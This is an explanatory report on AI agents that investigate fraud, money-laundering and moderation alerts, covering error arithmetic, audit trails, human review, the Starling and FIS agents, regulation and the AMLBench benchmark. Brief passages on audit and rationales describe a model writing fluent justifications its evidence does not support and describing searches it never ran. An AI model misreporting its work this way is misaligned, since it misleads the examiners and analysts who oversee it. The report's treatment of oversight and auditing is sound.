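# AI agents in fraud detection and content moderation: reliability, audit and human review

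## How fraud and moderation teams work, and what an agent does in them

Fraud detection means finding payments and accounts that criminals use to steal money. Banks usually run it alongside their anti-money-laundering work, which looks for customers who move the proceeds of crime. Content moderation means finding posts and accounts that break the law or a platform's rules, and deciding what to do about them. Companies usually call the team that does this "trust and safety". The two fields have different laws and vocabularies but work in much the same way. Software monitors far more activity than people could read and raises an alert when something looks wrong. A reviewer, such as a bank analyst or content moderator, then examines some of the alerts and decides what to do.

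Banks and platforms now use AI agents to work on alerts before they reach a reviewer. An agent is software built on a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to finish a task. A tool might be a search of the customer database or a command that freezes an account. The harm an agent can do depends a good deal on which tools it has and where in the process it is used.

### One card payment and one reported post

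Suppose someone buys a £900 phone online at three in the morning with a card whose owner normally buys groceries and train tickets. Detection happens while the shop waits for the bank's answer. Software checks the payment against a list of fixed rules, and a statistical model gives it a score. If the score is high enough, the software declines the payment and raises an alert. Often it also texts the cardholder to ask whether they made the payment. All this takes a few seconds and happens before anyone at the bank has seen the payment.

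The next stage is triage, which sorts alerts into those to close and those to investigate. If the cardholder confirms the payment, software can close the alert. If nobody replies, the alert waits in a queue until a reviewer or an agent investigates it by checking earlier spending, the device, the delivery address and other alerts at the same shop. Someone then decides the case, and the bank records the outcome as the alert's disposition. The disposition may be "closed", "confirmed fraud" or "escalated", which means passed from an agent to a reviewer or from a junior reviewer to a senior one. When fraud is confirmed, the bank issues a new card and perhaps a refund. In some cases the bank also sends a national authority a suspicious activity report (SAR), which is a confidential report of suspected crime. The last stage is appeal, which the customer starts. A customer may call to complain that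 the bank blocked an honest purchase, or dispute a strange charge on a statement, and the case opens again.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, divides moderation into four stages. In the first, people and language models label example posts, from which a detection model learns. In the detection stage, a small, fast model scores each new post. Large language models are often too slow and expensive to run on everything, so platforms keep them for ambiguous posts that small models get wrong, such as sarcasm or an insult that only makes sense in one culture. Suppose someone comments on a stranger's photograph, the small model doesn't flag the comment, and a user reports it as harassment. Software ranks the report against all the others, typically by how serious it looks and how many people have seen the post.

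At the review stage, a language model may summarise the thread for the moderator and draft an explanation for the comment's author. The moderator decides whether to leave the comment up, take it down or, in a serious or repeated case, disable the account temporarily or permanently. The author can usually appeal, and another reviewer or model then reviews the decision. The fourth stage is auditing, when the platform checks past decisions to see whether it has treated some groups of users worse than others.

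One difference between the two cases matters for everything that follows. Whether the cardholder bought the phone is a fact, and the cardholder knows it. Whether the comment is harassment depends on how one reads a rule, and careful people disagree. Kath and colleagues cite work on implicitly toxic statements in which human annotators reached only moderate agreement. So a bank can often find out later whether it was right about a card payment, while a platform may never get an answer that everyone accepts. (Money-laundering teams are closer to the platform here, since a launderer is not going to ring up and settle the matter.)

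### Rules, scores, labels and agents

People use "AI" for most of the software in this process, which hides some large differences.

A rule is a condition that a person writes down. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, Madhu Nadig, co-founder of the compliance-software company Flagright, gives the example of flagging any cash transaction above $10,000. A rule always gives the same result for the same payment, and anyone can explain why. A scoring model uses patterns from past cases to turn many features of a payment or post into one number. It catches combinations that no one thought to write a rule for, but its scores can be hard to explain.

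A language model that labels a single item, by contrast, receives only the post and the text of a policy, and returns a label, perhaps with a reason. If the post is an old joke between friends and the input doesn't show that they are friends, the label won't take the friendship into account.

Unlike a model that only labels content, an agent can investigate a case. It can open an earlier conversation, check whether two accounts follow each other, find previous reports, and then decide whether to search further. It may also act on what it finds. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* makes a similar distinction for banks between analytical AI that scores, generative AI that summarises and drafts for an investigator, and agentic AI that can carry an investigation from alert to closure. An agent can get a label wrong, as a labelling model can, but it can also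 fetch the wrong customer's record, stop searching too early, or take the wrong action after reaching a sound conclusion.

In Nadig's description of Flagright's product, rules still raise a bank's alerts. The bank uploads its standard operating procedures, which tell analysts what data to check and when to close or escalate an alert, and the system uses them to configure an agent. The agent can collect the evidence and write a summary for an analyst, which Nadig says cuts the average investigation from about five minutes to one, or it can investigate and close low-risk alerts without an analyst. These are a vendor's claims, and PYMNTS reports no measurements to support them, but the choice between the two modes is a real design choice. Starling, a British bank, and FIS, a supplier of banking software, also have agents that investigate money-laundering alerts.

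### Why most alerts are false

Fraud is rare, and that alone is enough to fill the queue with innocent people.

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. It finds 900 of the frauds but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments. The team receives 10,890 alerts, of which 900 are real.

Two terms describe the result. Recall is the share of real violations that the detector flags, here 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, here 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. If p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, r the recall and f the share of honest payments that the detector wrongly flags, then

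precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

When p is one in a thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 9%. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to about 47%. These figures are invented, and real rates differ between banks and between platforms, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.

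It also explains why companies want agents at this point in the process. At Nadig's figure of five minutes per alert, the 10,890 alerts would take analysts about 900 hours, and more than 90% of that time would be spent on honest customers.

Accuracy alone is a misleading basis for buying an agent, because software that closed every alert in this queue without looking at it would be right 92% of the time. A much better agent, one that correctly classified 95% of the real frauds and 95% of the false alerts, would pass about 1,355 cases to reviewers. Nearly two-thirds of those cases would be real fraud, a large improvement for reviewers over the 8% in the full queue. The agent would also close 45 real frauds, about one in every 210 of the roughly 9,500 alerts it closed.

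### Two errors, and who notices them

A false positive treats an innocent case as a violation, while a false negative treats a violation as innocent. The two errors affect different people and are discovered in different ways, which a single combined error rate hides.

A person affected by a false positive usually finds out at once, because their card is declined or they are locked out of their account. They know which company did it and have a strong reason to object. Some give up or can't find anyone to complain to, and a customer whom a bank wrongly names in a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) may never learn of it. Still, a company that wrongly penalizes many people will normally hear about it.

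When an agent wrongly closes a case, usually no one reports the mistake. The person who gains from it keeps quiet, and the person harmed often does not know that there was an alert or that software closed it. Someone who loses their savings to a scam advertisement, for example, cannot tell that the platform had already reviewed the advertisement and left it up. A cardholder may spot a fraudulent charge, and a user who reports a post may object when it stays up, but in money laundering no one is similarly placed to complain. McKinsey cites an Interpol estimate that the financial industry detects only about 2% of global financial crime flows, and whatever the exact figure, very few of the missed cases can have reached the bank as a complaint.

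This creates a bad incentive for any team that uses complaints to guide its decisions. An agent that closes too many cases shortens the queue, saves money and draws no complaints, so it looks excellent on the usual dashboard. The team can find the agent's mistakes only by deliberately reviewing closed cases.

### Reliability

A reliable agent reaches the right disposition, reaches the same one when given the same case again, handles cases unlike those in its tests, and has error rates that its owner knows. An agent can do well on some of these and badly on others.

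Nadig says that a bank can test an agent by running it on historical alerts and comparing its answers with the decisions of the bank's own analysts. This is a sensible first test, but it measures agreement with the analysts rather than accuracy. If the analysts wrongly closed a certain kind of case for years, an agent that made the same mistake would be scored as correct. Kath and colleagues report work in which some language models labelled too little content as abusive, while others, which their developers had tuned for safety, labelled too much. The models in that work, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, are now several generations old, so newer models may not show the same pattern. It still makes sense to count missed abuse and wrongly flagged content separately, because a model can make one error more often than the other.

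Consistency is a new concern with agents, because a fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* describes an October 2026 McKinsey report, which found that consistency across repeated runs ranged from 72% to 100% in published evaluations. At the low end, roughly one run in four gave a different answer to the same input. One bank in the report set minimum standards of 80% accuracy and 70% consistency for its customer onboarding process. Those minimums may be tolerable for a draft that a person will check, but they look low for a decision that takes effect without review, since two customers with identical records could get opposite results. High consistency alone is little evidence that an agent decides well, because software that closes every alert is also perfectly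 consistent.

Tests on old data help least with unusual cases. Last year's alerts contain no examples of a new kind of scam, and Kath and colleagues note that abuse often changes faster than the systems built to catch it. An agent should escalate a case that fits nothing in its procedures, rather than force it into the nearest familiar category.

The rarity of fraud also makes an agent's error rate hard to measure. The agent in the earlier example wrongly closed 45 frauds among some 9,500 closed alerts. If a manager pulls 100 of those closed alerts at random and has a reviewer rework them, there is about a 62% chance that the reviewer will find no mistakes, so a clean result would be almost no evidence of the agent's accuracy. The sample has to be much larger, or the bank has to weight it towards the riskier closures, and someone has to pay for the reviewers' time.

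### Auditability

An agent is auditable if someone who was not there can use its stored record, the audit trail, to reconstruct what it saw, did and decided. For the phone purchase, a useful trail would hold the customer data as it stood that night, the versions of the model and the bank's procedures, every search the agent ran and its result, the disposition, and any changes a reviewer made. It would hold the same for alerts that the agent closed, even though nobody will ask about them.

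A language model can write a fluent explanation for closing an alert even when the evidence doesn't support it, so a written explanation is not enough on its own. In The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, McKinsey describes a better arrangement, in which each claim in an agent's report links to its source data so that auditors and regulators can check it. McKinsey also says that these reports were more complete than analysts' reports when scored against a checklist, though a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion. McKinsey estimates that 30% to 50% of the agents in a network may have to work on quality checks and tracing.

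Practice seems to lag behind this. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, published its observations on firms' use of AI in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms did not test and govern AI in a structured way, which left gaps in auditability and documentation. Some had started using AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them.

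### Approval, veto and checks afterwards

A person can oversee an agent in three ways, and the phrase "human in the loop" blurs them.

With approval before action, the agent recommends an action, such as disabling an account, and a reviewer must agree before it happens. With a chance to veto, the agent announces an action and takes it after a set time unless a reviewer stops it, so the action goes ahead even if the reviewer is too busy to respond. With checks afterwards, the action takes effect immediately and reviewers later examine some or all of the results.

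Human approval is probably the safest option for an action that nobody can undo. But it only protects people if it is meaningful human review, which means the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome. According to McKinsey's article on agentic AI, one practitioner can typically supervise 20 or more agents. If 20 agents each finished a case every five minutes and the supervisor had to approve every case, that would leave 15 seconds per case. At that speed, very little would prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

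Cost, however, is a reason to check less. The October 2026 McKinsey report puts human oversight at 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent on a customer-service task in banking. It suggests sampling outputs instead of checking each one, but warns that in regulated work this is a decision about compliance as well as efficiency. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission also does not ask for human approval of every output or action, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*. It wants controls in proportion to an application's authority and possible impact.

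Proportionate review seems the right principle, but it is easy to apply badly. For example, a team might leave checks on closed alerts until later because the bank can always reopen them. But the bank will reopen an alert only if somebody finds the mistake, and by then the money may be gone.

### How widely banks use AI and agents

The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 58% of the financial firms surveyed use AI for fraud detection at the pilot stage or beyond. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026, with support from the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. More than half were fintechs, so the figure does not describe banks alone. Participation was voluntary and answers were self-reported, and the centre warns that firms keener on AI may have been more likely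 to respond.

The most relevant source on banks and money laundering is Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025), a survey of 125 banks and similar institutions. Its cover carries the web address of Hawk, a company that sells AI for this purpose, which is a reason for some caution. Every respondent reported some AI in fraud prevention, but only 33% had it in operation or at scale, while the rest were testing it, exploring it or leaving its use to individual employees. For monitoring transactions for money laundering, 22% had AI in operation or at scale. Agents were less common. About 21% of institutions used them in case investigation, 17% in fraud prevention and 11% in money-laundering monitoring.

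The best evidence on how much these agents may do on their own covers British finance in general. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA, drew detailed answers from 105 firms. According to the breakdown in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of firms used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that carry out actions within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents take actions such as initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

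Most firms say that people still decide, but the same survey suggests that many may not check what happens next. While 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract for the most important systems they buy from outside.

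## Two bank agents that investigate money-laundering alerts

Two agents that investigate money-laundering alerts made the news in October 2026, one at the British bank Starling and one that FIS offers to American banks. Starling's agent decides the alert itself, while the FIS agent recommends a decision and the case stays open until an analyst confirms it. The two investigate in much the same way, so comparing them should show fairly clearly how much difference the analyst's confirmation makes.

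### Starling: a decision in 17 seconds

The Paypers (2026), a payments trade publication, describes the work the agent takes over. An analyst who receives a money-laundering alert pulls the customer's identity file, the account history, details of the other parties to the payments, device and login records, and any earlier alerts. The analyst then writes down the reasons for closing the alert, escalating it or sending a suspicious activity report (SAR) to the National Crime Agency. This gathering and writing accounts for most of the cost, and backlogs form there when the number of alerts grows faster than the number of staff.

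Starling's agent receives an alert from the bank's monitoring systems, investigates it, produces the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling built the agent into its core banking engine, the software that holds the accounts and processes the payments, so the agent can read live activity and past behaviour directly without waiting for separate systems to send data.

"Issues a decision" could describe several different arrangements. The agent might permanently close low-risk alerts and pass the rest to an analyst, or an analyst might review every decision before it takes effect. Starling has not disclosed how much human review there is, so outsiders can't tell which arrangement it uses, or whether a person reads a SAR before it is filed. It also hasn't published alert volumes, false-positive rates or how long an investigation took before it introduced the agent. Without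 that earlier time, the 17-second figure doesn't show whether the agent saves time. The figure is also not evidence that the decisions are right.

It's also unclear what model the agent runs on. The Paypers reports that the bank owns both the data and the model, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it has not been disclosed whether the agent uses an outside company's language model or an in-house system. Another Starling agent, which checks for scams and is offered to about five million customers, runs on Google's Gemini. Who supplies the model matters for audit because an outside company can change or retire it on its own schedule.

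Bernadette Smith, Starling's chief customer and banking officer, expects that compliance will depend on agents that work in milliseconds. At that speed, people could check decisions only after they took effect. Even if each alert took 17 seconds, one copy of the agent handling them one at a time could finish about 5,000 a day, and a bank can run many copies. A mistake in the agent's instructions could affect many cases before anyone noticed.

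In 2024, before Starling had the agent, the FCA fined the bank £28,959,426 for failings in its sanctions screening and for repeatedly opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. The fine would have been nearly £41 million without a 30% discount for settling, according to the law firm CMS. Starling had grown from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, and its controls had not kept up. Until early 2023 it screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list. The bank said in May 2026 that it was in the process of leaving the restrictions the FCA had imposed in 2021, according to the Financial Times, as reported in PYMNTS's *Starling CEO Departing After 2 Years With Digital Bank* (2026).

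The FCA found that Starling had no management information on the volume and trend of its sanctions alerts, and no formal method for testing and calibrating the screening. Any bank that runs an agent needs both. These findings are not evidence of how Starling tests its agent today.

### FIS: a recommendation that an analyst confirms

In May 2026 FIS, a banking-software supplier, announced that it was building a financial-crime agent with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It named BMO and Amalgamated Bank as the first users. In October FIS put the agent on sale to any bank in the United States (FIS, 2026). The agent runs on Claude in FIS's private cloud, alongside the bank's existing monitoring and case-management systems.

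Suppose a bank's monitoring system flags a beach café whose cash deposits have risen from $4,000 a week to $9,500. The agent begins with what is normal for this customer: the type of business, its past activity and what the bank expects of it. Then it collects evidence from the bank's systems and compares the activity with known patterns of laundering. FIS gives almost this case as an example of a distinction the agent can draw. A seasonal rise in takings looks different from deposits that someone deliberately keeps just under the federal reporting threshold, which for cash is $10,000. (A deposit of $9,500 in July is awkward because it fits both stories.)

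The agent writes a summary, explains its reasoning and recommends what to do. Each statement in the summary links to the record, document or cheque image it is based on. The analyst accepts or overrides the recommendation, and the system logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the final decision. The agent also helps prepare the narrative section of a SAR. Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, said in the May announcement that every decision stays with the investigator. Sean Searby, Amalgamated's chief information and operations officer, says the investigator remains accountable for the final determination.

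Other vendors have made the same choice. In The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews*, the outsourcing company Genpact describes a product in which several agents split the investigation and an analyst must approve any regulated action.

Confirmation is a safeguard that a Starling-style agent may or may not have, and it catches some mistakes better than others. An analyst can spot a misread deposit slip by clicking through to the slip. But if the agent never looked at the café owner's second account, there is no link to it, and an analyst who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Starting from what is normal for the customer may add to this problem, because an agent that has already labelled the café a seasonal business could look for a seasonal pattern and find one that seems to confirm the label.

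### How much time the agents save

The figures that companies quote for these agents are mostly forecasts. Amalgamated expects the FIS agent to cut the time for first-level review of alerts by more than 90%, for second-level investigation of escalated cases by about 98%, and for preparing SAR narratives by more than 80%. The bank got these numbers by comparing its current workflows with what it expects the agent to be able to do. The Paypers (2026), reporting the launch, describes them as projections, not results from live use, and Amalgamated was still deploying the agent when it went on sale. A month later, PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* still gave the 98% as a projection. The May announcement was less precise, saying in one place that the agent would shorten investigations "from hours to minutes" and in another "from days to minutes".

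FIS cites an estimate by AnChain.AI, another vendor, that analysts spend 40% to 60% of an investigation assembling data. An agent that only assembled data would therefore save at most 60% of their time. To reach the 98% figure, it must also do nearly all of the analysis and writing, and the analyst must accept most of that work without redoing it. A case that used to take three hours would then take under four minutes of a person's time. At the first level, an alert that used to take five minutes would take 30 seconds or less.

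That may be plenty for an obviously innocent alert, but it seems very little for an escalated case, which somebody has already found hard to dismiss. Either the real saving will be smaller than projected, or the confirmation will be less thorough than "explicit analyst confirmation" suggests. A bank considering the product should find out which before buying it.

McKinsey's figures are more modest and at least partly based on experience. The Tribune reports that McKinsey expects agents to reduce the human effort in transaction-monitoring investigations by 30% to 50%, and that it has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40%. McKinsey sells advice to banks on such projects, and The Tribune doesn't say how many banks made these cuts or how they measured the time. Still, a 40% cut leaves an analyst with three of the original five minutes, which fits the statement by Hans-Georg Beyer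 of Commerzbank in the same report that "all judgments remain with our team".

| Figure | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|
| 17 seconds from alert to decision (Starling) | Reported speed of a deployed system, with no earlier time to compare |
| Over 90% less time on first-level alerts (Amalgamated) | Projection |
| About 98% less time on second-level cases (Amalgamated) | Projection |
| Over 80% less time on SAR narratives (Amalgamated) | Projection |
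| Up to 80% less handling time (Genpact) | Vendor's projection |
| More than 40% less human processing time (McKinsey) | Observed at banks, according to a firm that advises them |
| 30% to 50% less human effort (McKinsey) | Estimate of what banks could achieve |

These savings also leave out the cost of checking the agents' work. McKinsey estimates that quality checks and tracing may take up 30% to 50% of an agent network. At that share, a bank with ten investigating agents would need roughly four to ten more to check and document their work. If the checking agents run on the same language model as the investigating ones, they may well miss the same things, so people still need to look at closed cases.

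None of the figures in the table measures accuracy. Measuring it requires benchmarks, which the next section covers, or the bank's own records.

### What the audit trail must hold

Suppose the bank closes the alert on the café, and two years later prosecutors charge the owner with laundering drug money. An examiner, meaning an official who inspects banks for a supervisor, wants to know why the bank saw nothing wrong. Running the agent again won't answer the question. The customer's file has changed, the supplier may have retired the model, and the same model can give a different answer to the same input anyway. The stored record has to be enough by itself, and for an agent that means rather more than it did for an analyst:

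- The data as the agent saw it. If the bank raised the owner's risk rating in 2027, the record must still show the 2026 rating. A link to the live customer file is no use here, because it leads to today's version.
- Every tool call, which is a request the agent makes to another program, such as a search of the payments database. The record needs the exact request, the time and the full result. It also needs the failures. A search that timed out and a search that found nothing can look identical in a summary, and only one of them is evidence of innocence.
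- The versions of the model, the prompt (the written instructions the model receives) and the bank's procedure. Any one of them can change the outcome. If the bank reworded a line about seasonal businesses in June, the examiner needs to know whether this alert came before or after.
- The evidence for each claim. "Deposits rise every summer" should lead to the deposits from earlier summers.
- The disposition, with the time and the name of the person or system that made it final.
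- The reviewer's changes. The agent's original draft should survive next to the analyst's version, or nobody can tell later who introduced a mistake. A note of which documents the analyst opened would help too, since it is some evidence of whether the review was a real one.

FIS describes much of this, including links to the evidence and a log of the recommendation, the reasoning and the final decision. In its October release, FIS calls the audit trail complete but doesn't mention model or prompt versions, failed searches or data snapshots. It may well store all of these, but a buyer should ask whether it does.

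It is unclear what "produces the audit trail" means in Starling's case. Ordinary software around an agent can record each tool call as it happens, so the language model cannot leave anything out. A model can also write its own account afterward. Only the automatic log is good evidence of what happened, because a model can describe a search it never ran.

Links let an examiner check that each claim in a summary is true, but a summary containing only true claims can still mislead by leaving out the second account. To catch the omission, the examiner has to compare the full list of tool calls with what the procedure required.

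### Why a written rationale is not proof

Both systems keep reasons along with decisions, but those reasons may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

A language model writes by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the text so far. Once it has recommended closing the café's alert, the likely continuation is a sensible justification for closing it. The model has no record of its internal calculations to consult while writing. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is better because the written steps can influence the answer. But factors that don't appear in the text can also influence it, such as the order in which the evidence arrived or the customer's surname.

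The agent might lean towards closing an alert because nearly all the example cases in its prompt ended in closure, and then write two good paragraphs about the tourist season. The deposits are real and the links work, so an examiner who checked every claim would find nothing wrong but still not know why the agent closed the alert.

A bank can test for this by changing one detail and running the case again. If the bank deletes the earlier summers from the file and the agent still recommends closure, the season probably had little effect on the recommendation. If the bank swaps the owner's name for another and the recommendation changes, the name mattered, whatever reasons the agent gave. Because answers vary between runs, the bank has to run each version many times and compare how often each outcome comes up. The test can reveal tendencies, but it can't establish what happened inside the model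 during one particular decision.

People also give tidy reasons after the fact, so an analyst's case note does not reliably show how the analyst reached a decision. But a supervisor can question the analyst, and one analyst's bad habit affects only that analyst's cases. An agent's rationale saves the reader a lot of time but proves little about what caused the agent's decision, so it is safest to treat it as a set of claims to check against the evidence.

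### How many closed alerts to check

A bank has to have a reviewer rework a random sample of closed alerts to find those the agent closed wrongly. The reviewer should not see the agent's conclusion first, or the review will partly measure automation bias.

Suppose the reviewer reworks n closures and finds nothing wrong. If the true share of wrong closures is e, the chance of such a clean sample is

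(1 − e)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of e at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher error rate, a clean sample would be less likely than one in twenty. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so

e ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean samples, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1%, because at that rate the chance of drawing 300 clean samples would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. If the agent has closed 100,000 alerts, it could still have missed 1,000 cases.

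An error rate of "under 1%" among closed alerts can still mean fairly poor recall, the share of real cases that are caught. FIS cites an industry estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts are false. At those rates, a bank that closes 100,000 alerts would have roughly 5,000 to 11,000 real cases in the same batch. If it wrongly closed 1% of the 100,000, it would miss 1,000 real cases, or roughly a tenth to a fifth of them.

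To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the bank needs 3,000 samples with no errors. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of work, and a proper reinvestigation probably takes longer. If one of the 300 samples is wrong, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer spots every wrong closure in the sample. If reviewers would catch only half of them, finding no errors in 300 samples is still consistent with an error rate of about 2%, or 2,000 cases. Money laundering is hard to recognise, so I expect this to matter more here than for card fraud.

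A random sample can also miss a weakness in one kind of case. If 2,000 of the 100,000 closures involve companies with hidden owners, a sample of 300 would contain about six of them, and six clean results are compatible with an error rate as high as 39% in that group. A bank should therefore sample such groups separately and more heavily, in addition to the random sample it needs to estimate the overall rate. It should also start a new count when the model, prompt or procedure changes significantly, because the old sample only covers the previous version of the agent.

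All this applies to the FIS agent too. An analyst checks each case, but has already seen the agent's recommendation and may have only 30 seconds to decide. The bank still needs to review a sample of cases to find out how many mistakes get past both the agent and the analyst.

### What bank supervisors expect

The main American guidance on checking bank models used to be a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced both that letter and a 2021 statement on the models that banks use against money laundering. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

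A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for them. The definition of a model also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. So if a bank uses fixed rules to raise alerts and an agent to close them, the guidance may cover neither the rules nor the agent, although it would cover a statistical model that scored the same payments.

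The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Even for the models it covers, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies planned to ask for comments on how banks use AI, including agents.

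Its principles still carry over to agents reasonably well. "Effective challenge" means criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get changes made. A bank should validate a product it buys even when the vendor won't reveal the code, which applies directly to a bank buying the FIS agent. Outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what really happened, is harder to apply because a bank seldom learns the truth about suspected money laundering, so it has to use the reworked sample instead.

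The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who look at generative and agentic AI. "Super intelligence" has been the federal government's name for AI since an executive order in October. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC is the first federal bank regulator to issue a framework specific to AI. The law firm also notes that the wording is permissive, saying that banks "may" document one thing and "could" consider another. The framework creates no new requirements, and it doesn't apply to Amalgamated, which OCC examiners don't supervise because it has a New York charter.

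The OCC's (2026) central idea is that control could increase with "the potential consequences of an SI agent's failure or misuse", more than with its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists other factors an examiner may weigh, including whether the bank can reverse an action, how much the system may do unaided and whether anyone can trace its outputs. The framework outlines four levels of risk, the lowest for tools under full human control with no sensitive data and the highest for partly or fully autonomous systems with a large effect on customers or money.

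An agent that closes alerts on its own would rank higher on that scale than one that only recommends a decision. How much higher depends on whether an examiner considers a closure reversible, which is doubtful once the money has left.

The framework's approach to human review is close to the test of meaningful review used here. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that examiners may ask whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in. They could fairly ask about four minutes spent on a three-hour case. Under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough when its answers vary or when a supplier can change it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists several considerations for banks that it draws from the framework, including records good enough to reconstruct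 an AI system's significant actions, and procedures to suspend the system or reverse the harm.

British supervisors have relied more on general rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, has its own principles for model risk, which took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. Their definition of a model includes models whose output is not a number, so it seems to cover an agent that recommends closing an alert. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including those that make named senior managers answerable for their areas.

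Singapore has gone further towards guidance written for agents. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, and the draft expressly covered generative AI and agents. A bank would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. The rating would determine the controls, including human oversight, testing and monitoring. Starling's agent and FIS's would probably be rated differently on reliance even if they ran on the same model, because one bank relies on the agent for a decision and the other for a draft.

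## Tests of agents that investigate cases

Customer records are confidential, so outsiders can't reinvestigate a bank's closed alerts to test its agent. Researchers have to use public data or create synthetic data instead.

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an answer key, that uses public data from the Ethereum blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that anyone can read. It shows every transfer between addresses, which work like account numbers, but not who owns them. Thieves typically move stolen money through a chain of addresses, swap one cryptocurrency for another and mix the proceeds with unrelated funds. In each task, an agent must reconstruct the trail from a few known transfers.

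### How an AMLBench case works

The benchmark has 24 cases, all real incidents between 2018 and 2025. Each case has a file of transfers, an answer key and some starting clues. The smallest file has 32 transfers, and the largest, for the case involving the exchange Bybit, has 2.62 million. Each record gives the sender, recipient, asset, amount, time and transaction. The files include other activity by the accounts involved, so the agent has to separate the stolen money from it.

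The answer key marks which transfers were part of the laundering. It comes from two earlier studies of cryptocurrency laundering that Fu co-wrote, so the key isn't an independent check on the group's judgement.

The agent receives a case name, a time window, the clues (between one and 93 known transfers) and eight tools, but not the key. Four tools look up records, such as everything that went in or out of an address. The other four suggest patterns, such as a swap of one asset for another or a sum split between several addresses. These suggestions can be wrong, and the agent's instructions require it to check them against the records.

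Fu and colleagues also built the agent, AMLAgent, which combines a language model with written advice on tracing funds. In each of up to 50 rounds, the model reads what it has found so far and calls one or more tools. It then decides which address to examine next and whether to trace the money forwards or back to its source. If the history grows too long for the model to handle well, software condenses it, but the complete log is kept for scoring. At the end, the agent submits its reason for stopping and a list of the transfers it classifies as part of the incident.

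In the Vulcan Forged case, for example, the agent started with eight incoming transfers of a token called PYR and one later transfer of ether, Ethereum's own currency. It followed the PYR through several addresses, found a transaction in which someone exchanged it for ether, and then traced the ether to the later transfer. It looked at 1,299 transfers and submitted 712, all of which were in the answer key. The key contained another 378 that it did not submit.

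The scoring uses precision, here the share of submitted transfers that are in the key, and recall, the share of the key that the agent submitted. Fu and colleagues combine the two in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also record which relevant transfers appeared in the agent's search results. This distinguishes failing to find a transfer from finding it but leaving it out.

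### How well the agent did

Fu and colleagues ran AMLAgent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra once on each case. Average precision was 81% and average recall was 60%. The paper's abstract reports precision alongside "query coverage" of 85%, the share of relevant transfers that appeared anywhere in the search results. Recall is more relevant than query coverage to someone relying on the agent's final list.

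The averages cover an enormous range:

| Case | Transfers in file | In answer key | Submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium Finance | 50 | 45 | 45 | 98% | 98% |
| Vulcan Forged | 3,911 | 1,090 | 712 | 100% | 65% |
| ATO | 334 | 51 | 333 | 15% | 100% |
| BadgerDAO | 252 | 189 | 6 | 17% | 0.5% |
| Bybit | 2,616,736 | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94% | 1% |
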